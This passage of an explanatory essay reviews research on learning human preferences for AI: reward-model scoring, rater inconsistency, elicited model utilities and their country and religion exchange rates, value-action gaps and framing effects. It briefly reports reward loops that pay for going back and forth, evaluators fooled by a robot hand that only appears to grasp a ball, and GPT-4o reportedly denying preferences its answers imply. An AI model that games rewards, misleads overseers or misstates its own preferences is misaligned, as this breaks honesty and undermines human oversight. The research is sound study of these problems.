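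But comparisons of equally long trajectories reveal only differences in total score, so adding 1.5 to the score of every step would fit people's answers just as well. A step towards the destination would then score 1.5 and a step away −0.5. A van could increase its total forever by going back and forth without arriving, since it would gain 1 on every round trip. Shifting the scores down can instead make a system end a task that it should continue.

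Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned scores in 1,080 simulated runs, adding them up as rewards or taking the highest-scoring action at each step. The methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted the better method from whether going round in a loop earned a positive or negative total. Assuming the wrong model is often harmless, but it can occasionally reverse the purpose of a task. Including the period after a task ends in the training data, with a reward of zero, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

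This analysis also suggests a different way to interpret the scores used in chatbot training. Developers typically train a chatbot to maximise the score of each reply as if the conversation ended there. This ignores the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation if the score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for that effect. The code is the same under either interpretation, but the difference would matter if developers added up scores over a long conversation or task.

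### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model, rather than look for a model that fits people better. They used the same kind of delivery game and kept the payoffs fixed.

Showing people each route's partial return or regret moved their choices towards the corresponding model. In real training nobody knows these numbers, so the researchers next taught people to work them out, with ten people in each group. The teaching worked for both models in the original game. When people applied what they had learned to a different game, it still worked for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring.

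The simplest experiment changed only the question, and it comes close to isolating the difference between judging outcomes and judging choices. Nine people in each group saw the same pairs of routes and answered one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking about outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge by regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to produce a third pattern of answers instead moved answers significantly towards regret.

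These groups are too small to show how much wording matters in general. Training people this way would also be harder for moral questions, which have no agreed payoffs to keep fixed. If developers teach someone to count only outcomes, that person may stop reporting an objection to killing that they still hold. The reward model would then predict their trained answers well but represent their views badly.

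### Answers that change

The basic formula doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. If 90 out of 100 people always prefer A and the other ten always prefer B, the score gap between A and B is ln 9. The gap is the same if everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake one time in ten.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured inconsistency by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependent children, and past violent crimes. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session.

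People changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when a choice involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to one person's answers from different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Error rates were 5 to 16 per cent higher for the least stable people than for the most stable.

People's choices seemed to change for different reasons. Some people considered fewer features to simplify their approach, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but a list of choices doesn't show what caused each change.

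Ghafouri and colleagues found similar inconsistency in two existing datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that meant the same thing.

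When the same person rated closely matching items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent the raters were, because in four of the seven pairs of prompts, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For the three equivalent pairs, 29 per cent of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

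The less consistent raters in PluriHarms rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But the scale may produce part of this pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering might then remove people with moderate views along with careless raters. The researchers say it is still unclear whether filtering would improve reward models.

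### What a single comparison leaves out

Even someone who answers consistently may have views that no single comparison can express. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a person who doesn't want a self-driving car's programming to harm protected groups disproportionately. For that person, whether the car's decision in one crash is acceptable depends on what it does in others.

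Suppose a car must hit either a cyclist or a pedestrian in each of 100 crashes, and someone wants the two groups to share the harm equally. When forced to choose in single crashes, they spare the pedestrian 55 per cent of the time. The two outcomes' scores differ by only 0.2, but a car that always picks the higher-scoring outcome will hit the cyclist all 100 times. Flanigan and Si prove that some preferences of this kind can't be detected from comparisons of single cases, however many answers are collected.

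Forced choices also hide indecision. A person might be unable to choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers because both matter enormously, or between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag because neither matters. If they have to answer, they may choose arbitrarily in both cases, and both can look like near-ties. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. But real people might use the option to avoid difficult questions.

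### Judging machines and the people who program them

If the items describe an AI system's actions, people's answers may depend on whether they think about the humans behind it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save them but kill a fifth miner. Each participant judged one of four agents.

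| Who was judged | Diverting is permissible | They should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Some earlier studies reviewed by Chen and Xie found that people accept sacrifices from robots that they reject from humans, particularly when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. This experiment found no significant difference between the robot and the repairman. In the car experiments by Mayer, Buchner and Bell, people excused human drivers more readily than self-driving cars. People therefore don't seem to be more permissive towards machines in general.

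Mentioning the engineers made participants stricter. The paper calls the shift marked, but most people still approved of diverting the train, and some of the differences were only borderline significant. For example, approval was about 8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman on both questions, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.058.

Chen and Xie suggest either that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy or that people object to leaving such decisions to a machine. Either way, a rater who thinks of a chatbot as an independent agent may approve of behaviour they would criticise its developers for choosing.

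The wording of the question also mattered. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but that the agent should do it anyway. A system trained on these 89 people's answers about permissibility would not divert the train, but one trained on their answers about what the agent should do would divert it.

### Proposed remedies

Developers could ask people to judge both outcomes and acts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly suggest collecting separate datasets about outcomes and decisions. The first could teach a system that winning the lottery is better than losing, and the second that buying a ticket is a mistake. The same values explain both answers. But in the trapdoor case, someone may say that one death is better than five and that causing the one death is wrong. Asking both questions reveals this conflict but doesn't settle what the system should do.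 Developers could use judgments about acts to rule out some options and judgments about outcomes to choose among the rest, but this assumes that bringing about the best outcome is sometimes wrong, which consequentialists deny.

Another approach is to model the respondent's standpoint. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand looked as if it was holding the ball. If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could treat the approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for what the robot had done. Similarly, if someone who prefers "one person dies" is imagining an accident, developers shouldn't treat the answer as approval of a killing. So far this work is theoretical,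 and Lang and Forré accept that exact models of people's beliefs are unrealistic. Their method corrects only for what people believe happened, so it doesn't address differences that come from having a stake in the outcome or being the one who acts.

One-step hypotheticals are brief questions that lead someone to consider a case for the first time. An AI system would estimate how the person would react to each of a huge number of these questions if it were the first they had been asked that week. Keeping the questions short and separate is meant to stop the system from gradually changing the person's values. But nobody could check most of the estimates, because after the person answered one question, the next would no longer be the first that week. First reactions to unfamiliar cases are also likely to depend heavily on wording. The estimates would include many contradictions between answers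 to outside-view and embedded questions, and resolving them would require some other principle.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should be aligned with standards that suit their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, a hospital could decide that its system for allocating kidneys must ignore patients' criminal records, even if most people consider those records when choosing between two patients.

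This approach asks directly what a system in a particular role may do, so nobody has to infer it from a ranking of worlds. It could also include rules about fairness across many cases, which single comparisons miss. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a decisive argument for it, and they acknowledge that people often disagree about such standards. The people negotiating the hospital's rules would also have to decide whether to think as patients, doctors or healthy citizens, and they might agree on different rules from each position.

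## Language models that rank outcomes and then act

Researchers can put outside-view and embedded questions to a language model as well as to people. The model then compares outcomes itself instead of learning from people's comparisons. If its ranking of worlds predicted its choices, developers could inspect the ranking to predict how the model would act, or change the ranking and expect its behaviour to change too.

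### Asking a model which world it prefers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and had 23 language models compare them in pairs. The prompt presents the two options as "observations about the state of the world", followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must answer A or B.

The question is framed from the outside view, but many of the outcomes involve the respondent. "You receive a kayak" gives the respondent a stake, and "You save a child from terminal illness" also gives them a role. In other outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike, the respondent has no part.

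The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also presented the options in both orders, because models that are nearly indifferent tend to pick the same letter every time. They then fitted the kind of model that Noothigattu and colleagues used for Moral Machine voters, but gave each outcome its own variance σ² as well as an average utility μ:

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

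Suppose the average utilities of *x* and *y* differ by 1. If both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time. If both are 2, the figure falls to 69 per cent.

Larger models answered more coherently. One test counts cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted answers to new pairs more accurately for larger models than for smaller ones.

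Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Coherent answers to one kind of question are limited evidence for that. People could have ranked the road-safety programmes consistently with each method, choosing and matching, even if the two methods gave opposite rankings. The researchers varied the language, spelling, labels and phrasing of their question, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across versions. But every version asked for a choice between two described outcomes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current ones would answer.

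### How many lives equal one

The same method can estimate how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country *X*:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

GPT-4o would reportedly trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. When asked directly, it may deny having any such preference.

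These exchange rates depend on how much the number of lives affects the model's answers, as well as on how it treats the two countries. If the curves for countries *X* and *Y* have the same slope *a*, the numbers of people with equal utility satisfy

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y}=e^{(b_Y-b_X)/a}$$

Suppose *b* is 0.5 higher for *Y* than for *X*. About 1.6 people from *X* then equal one from *Y* if the slope is 1, but about 12 do if the slope is 0.2. A slightly biased model can therefore have an alarming exchange rate if its rankings barely depend on the number of people.

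GPT-4o's answers also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which Mazeika and colleagues call selfish. But it is unclear whom the model takes "you" to mean. In a smaller informal test, GPT-4o-mini gave a year of healthy life for "you" much less weight when a note explained that "you" meant an AI assistant. Without the note, it may have been answering as a human respondent would.

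### Hearing news or making a choice

One critic, who reran parts of the study with its published code, argued that the models might be reacting to the options as news. The original question could offer a choice between the rescue of 600 Christians and the rescue of 500 Muslims, with no information about what happens to the other group. A reader could take it to mean "Which of these would you be gladder to hear?"

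News also carries information about the rest of the world. The critic gave the example of a patient recovering from malaria. This is simply good news in Nigeria, where malaria is common, but in the United States it may also mean that the disease is spreading. Someone could therefore be gladder to hear about the Nigerian's recovery without thinking that Nigerian lives matter more.

To test the effect of wording, the critic stated both groups' fates in each option, so that one option became "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die". GPT-4o's exchange rates then moved much closer to 1.

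| | Original wording | Both fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Nigerian lives equal to one Japanese life | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Muslim lives equal to one atheist life | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them shrank. A utility scale that is stable under one wording can therefore misrepresent how large a model's biases are under another.

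The study's first author replied that the team had deliberately asked about the worlds the news implied, and that stating both fates describes different worlds, so we should expect the utilities to change. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that the original exchange rates don't show whom the model would save if it could save only one group, although the phrase "willing to trade off" suggests that they do.

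The author also said that adding "who would otherwise die" to the original descriptions barely changed the size of the utilities. The phrase makes clear that each group is in danger, but not that rescuing one means losing the other. On malaria, the author pointed out that the study's questions were about "terminal illness", which exists everywhere.

The author agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. Reasoning may not always help, since it moved GPT-5.4's valuation of a longer life further from people's.

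Even the critic's version is a question about which state of the world the model prefers. It makes the consequences clearer but doesn't give the model anything to do.

### From a ranking to a choice

Mazeika and colleagues compared rankings with answers to more embedded questions. One question was which single painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The question was open-ended, and the researchers checked whether the model named the painting whose rescue had the highest utility. On such questions, the largest models gave the highest-utility answer more than 60 per cent of the time.

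That shows a connection between ranking outcomes and choosing within a situation. But saving a painting doesn't require harming anyone, so the act doesn't conflict with the outcome. The footbridge case would be a harder test, because there the two can conflict.

The critic also objected that the models only said what they would do. The first author answered that a language model's words are effectively its actions. This is true when the words control something, such as a computer program or a bank transfer. But a question about a museum fire is recognisably hypothetical, and in the experiments with mice and meals, people sometimes chose differently when the dilemma was real.

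### Retraining a model to rank like a citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's ranking with a more representative one. They used Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, to simulate a citizens' assembly, in which members of the public, usually selected by lot, discuss a political question.

For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state. They randomly assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans and had the model vote as that person. If four of the six preferred outcome A, the target probability *p* for A was 4/6. Unlike members of a real assembly, the simulated citizens didn't discuss the questions.

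The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give A and B with the same probabilities as the assembly. For each question, training reduces

$$-p\ln P(\text{A})-(1-p)\ln P(\text{B})$$

which is lowest when the model's probability of answering A equals *p*. A second term keeps the model's internal processing of ordinary text close to what it was before.

There were 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes, of which the researchers used 10,196 for training and 2,550 for testing.

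| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions | 73.2% | 90.6% |
| Open-ended answers that name the highest-utility outcome | 36.6% | 30.0% |

The retraining clearly changed the model's ranking, but it is harder to say how far the change generalised. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test questions were probably new pairings of mostly familiar outcomes.

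The second row is more relevant to whether a new ranking leads to new behaviour. After retraining, seven in ten open-ended answers still differed from the one the model's own utilities favoured. Mazeika and colleagues say the model mostly kept its tendency to follow its utilities, but that tendency was weak to begin with and became weaker. They didn't report whether the open-ended answers moved towards what the assembly would have chosen.

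The retrained model also became less politically biased, according to the researchers' chart of its views on US policies. The researchers instructed simulated Democrats not to adopt far-left views and simulated Republicans not to adopt moderate ones, which would tend to move the assembly to the right and may have contributed to this change. The experiment shows that developers can train a model on a set of outcome rankings, but it doesn't show that these were the public's rankings, because a language model played every citizen.

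### Stated principles and choices in context

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Researchers have borrowed the terms for language models, although the "revealed" choices are usually answers to written dilemmas, which are closer to statements about what one would do than to actions.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether they accepted 23 general principles, then gave them specific cases. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it chose the matching option. The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions.

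In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve to save five pedestrians when this meant hitting one person, but not when it meant hitting two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from the stated principle, although the model had agreed only to sacrificing one life. Its explanation was less consistent than its choice, because it objected to deliberately targeting new victims, which swerving into one person also does.

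Another example changed who insisted on equal bonuses. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees' pay should reflect their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed less insisted on equal bonuses, the model attributed this to greed. When "you" had contributed less and insisted on the same thing, it chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. This resembles the self-serving judgments of people with a stake, but the question was about motives, so the answers don't show that the model had abandoned its view about pay.

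Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used a much larger set of cases. For each combination of 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values, such as equality and social power, they generated one action that expressed the value and one that opposed it, 14,784 actions in all. They prompted seven models to agree or disagree with the value in each combination and, separately, to choose between the two actions.

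The researchers report poor agreement, with F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Yet GPT-4o-mini's two answers conflicted in only 15.5 per cent of cases. The measures differ because the F1 score, with rejection of a value coded as 1, leaves out cases where a model accepts a value both times. The low F1 scores are therefore stronger evidence that stated rejections are a poor guide to choices than that models usually contradict themselves.

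Whether a model may decline to choose also makes a large difference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 models in two ways, by asking which of two values mattered more and by using choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The study then varied whether models could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the two rankings |
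|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely between models |
| Only when comparing values | Substantially higher for many models |
| In both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

Letting one large Llama model give neutral answers about values raised the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.7. Without that option, its answers had apparently mixed firm priorities with arbitrary picks, as Flanigan and Si's work on indecision would suggest.

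Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers, and many models gave few others. If a model answers "depends" in 95 per cent of the dilemmas, only 150 choices remain for ranking 16 values, which form 120 pairs. A ranking based on so few choices will be mostly noise, so the collapse in the last row doesn't mean that models acted against their values.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This often made its choices match the ranking less closely, and did so for every Claude model they tested, so it is not a reliable way to make a model act on its stated values.

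### Comparing models with people

Few of these studies asked people the same questions, so most can't show that a model's inconsistencies reflect human ones. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) made that comparison in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages, and added one of three kinds of detail. Some versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and some made the people in danger close to the respondent, for example by replacing the hostages with "your family".

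The researchers tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The added details usually made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The researchers then gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a scenario. People were also more willing to break the rule, by 12 points when the people in danger were close to them, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 8 when the benefits were explicit. Most models showed the opposite pattern, responding most to explicit benefits.

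A model could resemble people on average and still differ from them in individual scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unusual in responding most to suffering and relationships, as people did. But the scenarios where these details affected the model most weren't reliably the ones where they affected people most. The correlations were 0.20 for suffering and 0.09 for relationships, and with at most 20 scenarios, any correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

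Agreement on the original dilemmas didn't guarantee a similar response to the added details either. One small model agreed with people in only 35 per cent of the original scenarios, yet its reactions to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. Researchers using a model in place of survey respondents would therefore need to check it against people in each framing.

The "your family" version is the most relevant to embedded framing because it changes the respondent's imagined stake but not the act or the number of lives. People may think they owe more to their families, so a shift in their answers isn't necessarily a mistake. A language model has no family, so it is less clear whose obligations its answer should reflect.

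### Reducing the effect of framing

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make models' decisions more stable. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to emphasise particular values, to describe consequences as immediate or long-term, or to make an option more vivid. The last two methods draw partly on construal-level theory. The table shows how often each kind of rewriting changed a model's decision, with the figure for an ordinary paraphrase in brackets.

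| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Immediate or long-term | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vividness had no more effect than paraphrasing. Emphasising values had the largest effect, but the researchers chose the emphasis to favour whichever option the model had originally rejected. The figures therefore measure how easily someone can push these models towards a different answer, not how often their answers would change in ordinary use.

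The facts also probably didn't always stay the same. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator could reasonably delete the first and keep the second. A consequence arriving in several months instead of this week can also be a good reason to choose differently.

Instructing the models to judge objectively made their decisions change more often, just over half the time, which is about as often as two unrelated coin tosses would differ. Hwang and colleagues had more success when they changed a model's internal activity as well as its instructions. They told the model to rely on its core values, shifted its internal state towards the one it has when describing those values, and removed patterns associated with time and vividness. Overall, the share of changed decisions fell from 28.6 to 13.2 per cent for Llama, from 21.9 to 18.2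 for Mistral and from 32.3 to 21.1 for Qwen.

Sauter and Schirmer used a related technique to make Llama-3.1-8B respond either less or more to context, which lowered its scores on general tests by one to three percentage points. They suggest that an AI system for legal work might need to follow rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need to take relationships into account.

The main evidence for both methods comes from small models released in 2024, although Hwang and colleagues report that their method also works on larger ones. Neither method distinguishes a misleading description from a relevant fact. A model that gives the same answer however someone describes a case may also give the same answer when the facts of the case change.
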